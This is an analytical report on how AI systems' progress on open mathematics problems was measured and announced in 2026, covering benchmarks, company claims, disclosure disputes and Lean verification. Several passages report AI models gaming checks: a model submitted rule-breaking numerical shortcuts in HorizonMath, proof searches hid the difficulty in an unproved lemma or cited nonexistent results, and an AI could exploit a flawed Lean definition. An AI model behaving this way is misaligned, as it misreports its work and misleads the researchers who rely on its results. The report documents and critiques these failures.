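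The list began as a pilot with 14 problems in January 2026 and had 50 by the end of July. Editors sort the problems into four tiers, which Epoch AI defines by how mathematicians would react to a solution. The examples come from the pilot.

| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have tried the problem, but no large research programme depends on it | Networks that improve a bound in Ramsey theory |
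| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce results like it regularly | Surfaces with as many singular points as desired |
| Major advance | Mathematicians across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries |
| Breakthrough | It could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics | An algorithm to tell whether passing a knot through itself once can untie it |

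The mathematicians who proposed the pilot problems also guessed how long the best-suited person would need for an even chance of solving each one. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, though they warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the pilot problems. The models could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but they made little progress on the real problems, and sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

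By August some of the harder problems had been solved, but it wasn't always clear who deserved the credit. A team had found the degree-23 polynomial with the help of AI, and one member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI recorded that problem as solved by humans. A day later it provisionally recorded the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude.

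At that time, Epoch AI credited a solution to AI only if the AI had worked autonomously. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but people directed the work, and applied it to several problems. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions when only two categories are used. Its earlier rule counted them as human solutions, so the number of AI successes can rise without any new problems being solved.

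Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this list. It retires each problem once somebody solves it, so later models attempt a different set. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept, because the object may not exist or may be too large to check. Some programs were also unreliable. Epoch AI removed the knot problem, its example of a breakthrough, after deciding the program might not accept a correct solution.

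HorizonMath uses similar checks but does report scores. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5%. But seven of the 13 were among the ten calibration problems, which have known solutions. The model solved six of the 103 open problems, or just under 6%. Two of those six answers improved on published bounds, and the other four were exact formulas that matched the correct value numerically.

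Answers with the right numerical value often broke the rules, which forbid shortcuts such as typing in the known decimal value or calculating the original integral numerically. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that broke the rules this way when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Wang and colleagues used another language model to filter them out. Without that filter, the score would have been several times too high.

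### Google DeepMind's search

Most of the FrontierMath Erdős statements come from a public collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are problems that people have solved in ordinary prose, and the rest are textbook results and tests of the definitions. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't express the intended mathematics. AI systems help find these errors, since an unexpectedly easy proof often means the Lean translation is wrong.

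In May 2026, DeepMind reported the results of running its AlphaProof Nexus system on all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes an outline of a proof in Lean and marks each gap with the placeholder "sorry". Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the outline. The full system also uses AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier olympiad system, to try to fill the gaps. It also keeps multiple outlines, which a cheaper model ranks so that the search concentrates on the more promising ones. The search stopped if it had found no proof after 3,000 rounds.

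The system solved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine come from seven Erdős problems, of which four are unambiguously settled. The answer to a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two are still open because the system proved only some parts or a variant.

One of these open problems, number 138, has at least three versions, so a report that AI made progress on it could refer to different results. The problem concerns W(k), the smallest N for which every colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to N with two colours contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. DeepMind's system proved that the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. Another system later proved that W(k) grows faster than 2^k. The version that Bloom chose for FrontierMath Erdős states that W(k) eventually outgrows c^k for every fixed number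 c. Astra didn't solve that version in any of Epoch AI's attempts.

DeepMind gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, but this leaves out the 344 failed searches. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine statements proved. The actual total could well be higher, because the failed searches had to run to the limit.

The researchers also looked at outlines from a sample of the failures. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the original question, even when they told it not to. It also cited "established results" that did not exist. First Proof's referees had to find mistakes like these by reading, whereas Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

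A much simpler agent, which used only Gemini and Lean's error messages, also solved all nine statements, though it cost more on the harder ones. This suggests that the elaborate search saved money but wasn't essential. But DeepMind tried the simple agent only on statements the full system had already solved, so the test doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved.

### Easier conjectures and cheaper solutions

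DeepMind's full system did better on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work for sequences such as the primes. It proved 44 of them, or 9%. These conjectures were easier partly because DeepMind had used Gemini to pick problems that weren't famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same conjectures to newer general-purpose models with simple tools and a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. The simple set-up evidently wasn't much of a handicap, but it may not have helped either, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are two to three months newer than the model in DeepMind's system.

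Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it settled, and DeepMind told Adamczewski that its average was roughly the same. These averages again leave out the failures. If Opus 4.8 used its full $50 on each of the 345 conjectures it didn't settle, the cost per solution was about $127. That is far below the $10,000 for FrontierMath Erdős, but the results are much less important. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. For almost half of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references. Adamczewski didn't recheck the translations, and a mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle.

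Two further trials recorded failures as well as successes. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a simple loop on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, and it settled eight. It also disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing a condition. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary prose, autonomously solved four of the 700 open Erdős problems it considered.

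| System | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Open Erdős problems | 4 of 700 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | All Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures | 9 of 353 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Erdős statements that Bloom chose for difficulty and interest | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | Open targets from Formal Conjectures | 8 of 236 | 3.4% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | OEIS conjectures that looked suitable for automated proof | 44 of 492 | 9% |
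| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same OEIS conjectures | 147 of 492 | 30% |

A success rate on open problems depends on the list as well as the system, so AlphaProof Nexus and Astra may not be equally capable even though they solved almost the same percentage of the Erdős problems they attempted. Bloom had left the obscure problems with easy solutions out of his list, so solving 2.9% of it is a much greater achievement than solving 2.5% of all the available problems.

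### Lean, budgets and narrow fields

Most of these success rates may understate mathematical ability because the models had to write their proofs in Lean. In Adamczewski's trial, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 settled 43% and 44% of a random sample of 100 of the OEIS conjectures, with a limit of $200 each. Both scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, which allowed a larger budget and also required Lean proofs. The Lean requirement alone can't explain that difference, although proofs of deeper results tend to be harder to formalise.

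In the other comparison, by Moalla and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol settled 3.4% of the open targets and proved 78 of 100 statements from the same collection that mathematicians had already solved in prose. The model can therefore often produce a Lean proof when the mathematics is not too hard for it. Its 22 failures include statements with published proofs, so having to write in Lean probably also stops it from solving some open problems. But solutions to some of the 78 may have been in its training data, which would make the gap between solved and open problems look larger than it is.

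Spending more also raised the success rate on the OEIS conjectures, by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, a model that settles 44% at $200 per conjecture would need about $2,000 per conjecture to reach 54%. The trend may not continue that far or apply to harder problems. Neither the offline library nor a more elaborate agent made a difference to the OEIS results.

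FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for partial progress either. If a model showed that proving a conjecture would also solve a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians might regard that as the best result to expect on the conjecture for now, but the model would score zero, the same as one that had found nothing.

All these lists favour a few fields. Number theory and combinatorics make up more than half of Formal Conjectures, and FrontierMath: Open Problems also favours them. Problems in these fields often have short statements that need few definitions, which makes them easier to write in Lean or to check by computer. In other fields, Lean's library may lack the definitions needed even to state a question. The evidence from those fields is limited. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried their system on four open problems in algebraic geometry, and it solved two, one of which had been open for about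 15 years. That success rate is far higher than on the Erdős problems, but with only four problems, the difference could easily be due to which ones they picked.

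## Results announced by AI companies

AI companies have announced solutions to problems that are far more famous than those AI systems have solved in controlled trials. These announcements are observational evidence, because the companies chose the problems, how much to spend and which results to publish. They still matter because people use benchmark scores to predict, among other things, whether AI can solve open problems. The table lists the main announcements and how far others had checked them by the start of December 2026.

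| Announced | Claim | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | False, because the solutions were already in the literature |
| 20 May 2026 | The unit distance conjecture is false | Outside mathematicians reviewed the proof |
| 19 July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions | The counterexample is an explicit formula that anyone can test |
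| 1 August | New results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science | OpenAI released Lean proofs |
| 8 September | A solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem | It appears correct, but experts haven't fully vetted it |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts, with solutions to hundreds of open problems | About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts |
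| 26 October | The Kakeya conjecture is true in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists | Five physicists accept the Lean proof, but a critic disputes what it establishes |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | The Lean community has certified the proof |

### Old solutions and easy versions

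In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, objected right away. "Open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing work that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared.

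The search was useful, since relevant papers are hard to find when mathematicians use different terms for the same thing. But a reader who took the announcement literally would have credited GPT-5 with ten discoveries, although it had made none.

A month later Harmonic, an AI company, announced that its system Aristotle had taken six hours to solve Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. A proof checker confirmed the result, so this time the proof was both new and correct. But according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, Bloom pointed out that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which was about as difficult as a competition problem.

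Tao found that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. In its simplest form, the criterion applies to a list of whole numbers that starts with 1, in which each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it. Every positive whole number is then a sum of different numbers from the list. For example, the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on qualifies because 8 is one more than 1 + 2 + 4. Experts had overlooked the connection for years, which shows that a problem can stay open for 30 years simply because nobody has looked at it carefully.

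### Famous problems

The results of 2026 are harder to dismiss. Suppose you place points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A row of 100 evenly spaced points gives 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 grid gives 180. Other arrangements give more, but in 1946 Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. OKDiario's *Los matemáticos avisan* reports that OpenAI published the proof together with reviews by outside mathematicians. A Lean version of the proof has since become available to check.

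Adamczewski and Bloom call this result, along with AI solutions to two other famous Erdős problems (numbers 146 and 183), a "watershed moment" for AI in research. Bloom's opinion carries some weight because he had corrected the October 2025 claim and played down Harmonic's.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to move the points of a space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can reverse the map. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate reverses it.

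In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional map for which the Jacobian conjecture fails. He said that he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5. Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample without relying on Anthropic, by calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and confirming that it sends two points to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Readers still have to rely on Alpöge's account of how much of the search he did himself.

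OpenAI followed on 1 August with results on ten problems, several of them posed by Erdős. It supplied Lean proofs, which settle most doubts about correctness but don't show how many other problems the model had tried.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians don't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can become infinite. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of them since 2000. Before this year, only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved.

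On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the problem. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalise and verify.

How much humans helped is disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on the same problem with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer using the approach he and Alpöge were following. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the two men alleged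 that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that the company denied it.

If the allegation is true, humans supplied the approach, which is often the hardest part. Even if it's false, OpenAI had an advantage that researchers seldom have. It knew that one of the most famous problems in mathematics would probably be solved soon, which is a good reason to use a lot of computing power on that problem instead of another.

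In November, OpenAI's proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they hadn't fully vetted it, according to an AFP report in Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is harder to vet because its Lean code doesn't match the argument in its paper.

Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result of their own on 20 November. Their 79-page paper claims that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the proof depends on a numerical certificate, which the pair hadn't yet released.

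### The 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and released the results it considered significant enough. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major question about which computing problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

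OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

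Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this is not the error rate, because it includes only errors that somebody found within a day and that were serious enough for a withdrawal. Nobody could have read more than a small part of the release by then.

According to the repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, is mainly worried about the rest. He expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors that may be serious.

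Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified in Lean, far below the overall figure of 42%. His sample came from a single field, and he looked at the manuscripts soon after their release. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs. Still, a number theorist who relied on the 42% figure would have greatly overestimated how many of these papers Lean had checked.

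Opinions of the writing also varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, of Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it.

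Lee tried to check one of the best-known results with GPT-5.6 Sol and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. This is weak evidence against the result, since AI judges make many mistakes, but it shows that a public model can't replace a specialist, and specialists are short of time. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* reports that Tao said the AI had settled about a dozen questions in his own area and he hadn't managed to read all the proofs.

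### What the 4,000 problems tell us

The figure of 4,000 is the closest thing to a denominator that any of these announcements provides. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%. (Dividing 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18%, but that counts some results more than once.)

The 9% figure could be too low or too high. OpenAI left out results that it didn't consider significant, so the model may have solved more than 372 problems. Some of the results without Lean proofs may be wrong, in which case it solved fewer. A family can also contain answers to more than one problem.

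Even if the 9% success rate is right, nobody outside OpenAI knows which problems it was measured on. Suppose that 1,000 of the problems were fairly easy and the model solved 35% of them, while the other 3,000 were hard and it solved 0.7%. It would then have solved 350 + 21 = 371 problems, or about 9% overall. A mathematician who expected a 9% chance of success on a hard problem would overestimate it by a factor of about 13. Specialists could judge how hard the problems were if they had a list of the ones the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish that list, and says that this is how open science works.

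It isn't clear who posed the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had generated them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this. It matters because a solver who can choose the questions can achieve almost any success rate, for example by posing only questions it has already answered.

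Questions that a model invents may also be less interesting. Lauren Williams told the Washington Post that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that the answer probably wouldn't be worth finding out.

The published figure for thinking time has a similar gap. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. The true figure may be higher, because in Epoch AI's trial most of the money went on problems the model never solved.

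### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a needle of length 1 pointing in every direction. In the plane, such a set can have zero area because the needles can overlap heavily. The conjecture is that the set is still two-dimensional, meaning that covering it with tiny squares takes nearly as many squares as covering an ordinary shape. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians had proved the conjecture in up to three dimensions, and that OpenAI claims a proof for every number of dimensions.

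The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied at once. Each condition involves up to three variables, and each variable is either true or false. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. There are faster methods than trying them all, but according to the hypothesis every method needs at least about c^n steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c greater than 1.

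If OpenAI's disproof is right, there is no such limit, and for any c above 1 some method needs no more than about c^n steps. With 100 variables, 2^n is about 10^30, while 1.1^n is only about 14,000. The new methods may still be useless in practice if they also require a large fixed number of steps. Many results in computer science assume the hypothesis is true, so researchers would have to reconsider them.

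OpenAI published the model's output for both of these results. It shared the third proof, which is 1,147 pages long, only with a committee of five physicists.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Solving the Millennium Prize problem requires proving first that the theory exists, meaning that its equations make mathematical sense without simplifying approximations, and then that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part.

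The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that committee members checked whether the Lean proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the right problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone". He also said that it built on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and that people would have finished that work by the 1990s if there had been ten Balabans. He thinks a proof of the mass gap is still far off.

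Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagrees that OpenAI has solved even the first part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (Woit, 2026), he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes existence proofs by "compactness" unless the solver also establishes other properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations in a sequence converge to a limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has no single limit, but some of its terms converge to 0 and others to 1. A compactness argument would show that some terms converge without showing which limit they have.

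Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Witten, is on the committee, so the people best placed to interpret the rule don't seem to share Woit's view of the result. But Lean can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which theorem must be proved to solve the problem.

The committee released the 1,147 pages in late November after criticism of the secrecy. OpenAI had also claimed results about other physical theories, including a "unified completion of the Standard Model" of particle physics. The committee's assessments of these results are still very incomplete. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026) objects that the model's construction can't be a completion of the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory.

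### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals 0) are closely connected to the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2.

The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would limit how irregular the primes can be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) explains that a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262. For numbers too large to check, mathematicians need a proven limit on the error. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x above about 2,700 is at most √x × ln(x) / (8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion.

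One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The error could then be as large as roughly x^(7/8). For x equal to a trillion, that is about 32 billion, almost as many as there are primes below a trillion, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger numbers. Even so, Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that he had never expected to see this weaker result proved in his lifetime.

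On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no ordinary paper. An attempt to write one had reached more than 250,000 pages.

The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

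- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge's proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland also verified it on his own computer. Some early news reports said that nobody outside the project had compared the statement with the real problem, but these checks have made those reports out of date. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every function to which mathematicians have extended it.

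The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing doesn't indicate doubt, because the institute considers a prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Claude didn't work autonomously. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude supplied what Alpöge considers the most surprising step, a very long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

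On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. If his proof holds up, it would show that the hypothesis could be proved without AI, though this would not lessen Claude's contribution to the other proof.

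### Five weaknesses in the evidence

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical abilities hadn't come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom draw four shortcomings from Tao's account and add a fifth:

- Companies announce their successes but not their failures.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost.
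- It is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the work.
- It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.
- Nobody compares different models on the same problems.

The October release is the only one of these announcements that partly fixes the first problem. For the others, the public knows which problems the companies solved and almost nothing about the ones they tried and didn't solve. In August, Anthropic said it had been working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. If it hadn't said so, nobody outside the company would have known about that attempt until a later one succeeded.

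The costs seem to vary enormously. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for about 100 years in total. Buckmaster and Alpöge put the computing cost at about $15 million. That is 50,000 times the $300 that Epoch AI allowed for each Erdős problem, so a model's failure in Epoch AI's trial is weak evidence of what its developer could do with it. The October results cost far less on average, at least for the attempts that succeeded.

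Alpöge's account of the human guidance in the Riemann proof is unusually frank, but it is one participant's recollection. Outsiders would need the prompts and the full conversation record to judge who contributed what. With such records, they might also be able to tell whether the allegation in the Navier–Stokes dispute is true.

The cases also differ widely in how much of each result came from earlier work. GPT-5's ten Erdős "solutions" of 2025 were all already in the literature. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof extends Balaban's programme. Keating said that OpenAI's weaker Riemann result used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. His first impression of Alpöge and Claude's proof was that it used something completely different, but it will take months to find out how new the ideas are.

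The Navier–Stokes allegation involves unpublished ideas, so nobody could detect this kind of contamination by searching the literature. Such worries have made some mathematicians more secretive. Conrad said that Masullo avoided AI partly because his ideas might appear uncredited in a model's proof.

Comparing models is hardest, because some haven't been publicly identified. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the October manuscripts, and Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he used. Without knowing the model, nobody can look up its benchmark scores and check whether they predicted its results.

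Tao also mentions non-scientific incentives. Alpöge published his proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. His motives don't affect whether the Lean proof is correct. Incentives matter more for what Lean can't check, such as how a company describes a result and which failures it doesn't disclose.

### Rules for disclosure

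Mathematicians have tried to get companies to disclose more. The Leiden Declaration, published in June with the support of the International Mathematical Union, calls for transparency, proper attribution, and human review and correction. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI for leaving no time to write up the work properly or cite earlier work.

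The dispute also led to the creation of an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. On 29 September the group recommended that AI companies disclose more about how they obtained their results, including which model they used. OpenAI consulted the group about the October release, though the group hasn't endorsed the findings.

OpenAI followed this advice only in part. It published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. Much of the human review that the Leiden Declaration calls for could therefore begin only after publication.

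According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), three weeks later OpenAI withheld the Yang–Mills proof, and the advisory group called for its immediate release. The committee argued that it was responsible for checking such an important claim before distributing it. That would be a good argument if OpenAI had also held back the announcement, but the public had the claim without a proof for two weeks, and the written version took about two more weeks to appear.

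A release like October's could be close to a controlled trial, but OpenAI would have to publish the list of 4,000 problems, who or what chose them, and the number of attempts and cost for each problem. Publishing the list before the run would be better still. Companies may not want to do this, since competitors could use a list of failures to decide which problems to try. But they could publish an encrypted list first and release the key later, as First Proof did with its answers.

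### What a one-sided record can prove

Unreported failures don't affect whether a proof is correct, so a proof that independent people have checked shows that a result of that kind is possible. AI has now helped to solve several famous open problems, and even one case would be enough to refute the claim that it can't.

The results differ in what they show is possible. The Riemann proof shows that an expert number theorist and Claude could solve the problem together in weeks. It doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone, or that a less capable mathematician could have done it with Claude.

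A record of successes alone can't show how often AI succeeds, which most people who want to use it need to know. For example, a doctoral student deciding whether to spend a month checking a model's proof of a lemma needs to know how often such proofs are right.

The Millennium Prize problems are a partial exception. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, so AI companies could not have picked them from thousands of obscure questions for being easy. Six were still unsolved at the start of 2026. By December, AI had contributed to a certified proof of one, an apparently correct solution to a case of another, and a disputed solution to part of a third.

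Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts they made on the remaining problems or what they spent on them. A company's silence about a problem doesn't mean that its model has failed to solve it. OpenAI's model produced its written Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, but the company didn't announce it until almost seven weeks later, so a count of announcements at the beginning of October would have shown no progress on that problem.

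## Formal proofs in Lean

Experts have read few of the long proofs that AI companies released in 2026, but Lean has checked many of them. Mathematicians therefore want AI systems that can formalise mathematics as well as discover it. Formal benchmarks, in which the problems and proofs are written in Lean, seem the obvious way to predict which systems can. But formalising a result can require three different abilities:

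- finding a proof of a statement that is already in Lean
- translating a statement from prose into Lean
- turning a long written proof into code, along with any background theory that Lean's library lacks

Most formal benchmarks test only the ability to find a proof.

### What Lean checks

The sum of two even numbers is even. To prove this in prose, write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also even. In Lean, the theorem and its proof could look like this:

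```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

Everything before ":= by" is the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the statement is that if a is twice some whole number m and b is twice some whole number n, then a + b is twice some whole number k. The first two lines of the proof pick out m and n, and the last line gives m + n as the value of k. The built-in procedure "omega" does the algebra. If the last line gave m × n instead, Lean would report an error.

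Lean's guarantee holds no matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. The main exception is a bug in Lean itself. Epoch AI assumes that such bugs exist but expects false proofs to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a short news summary, mentions a bug from the summer of 2026 that briefly made Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Running several independent checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis, reduces this risk.

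Mistakes in the statement are a bigger problem. If someone typed the theorem above without the last "2 *", it would mean only that a + b equals some whole number k, which is trivially true. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the theorem would still be named "even_sum".

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that is harder to spot. In simplified form, a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which the equation x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. A faithful translator would therefore have to report the problem. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. An AI can use that function to translate the definition and then prove facts about the number, and Lean will accept the proofs.

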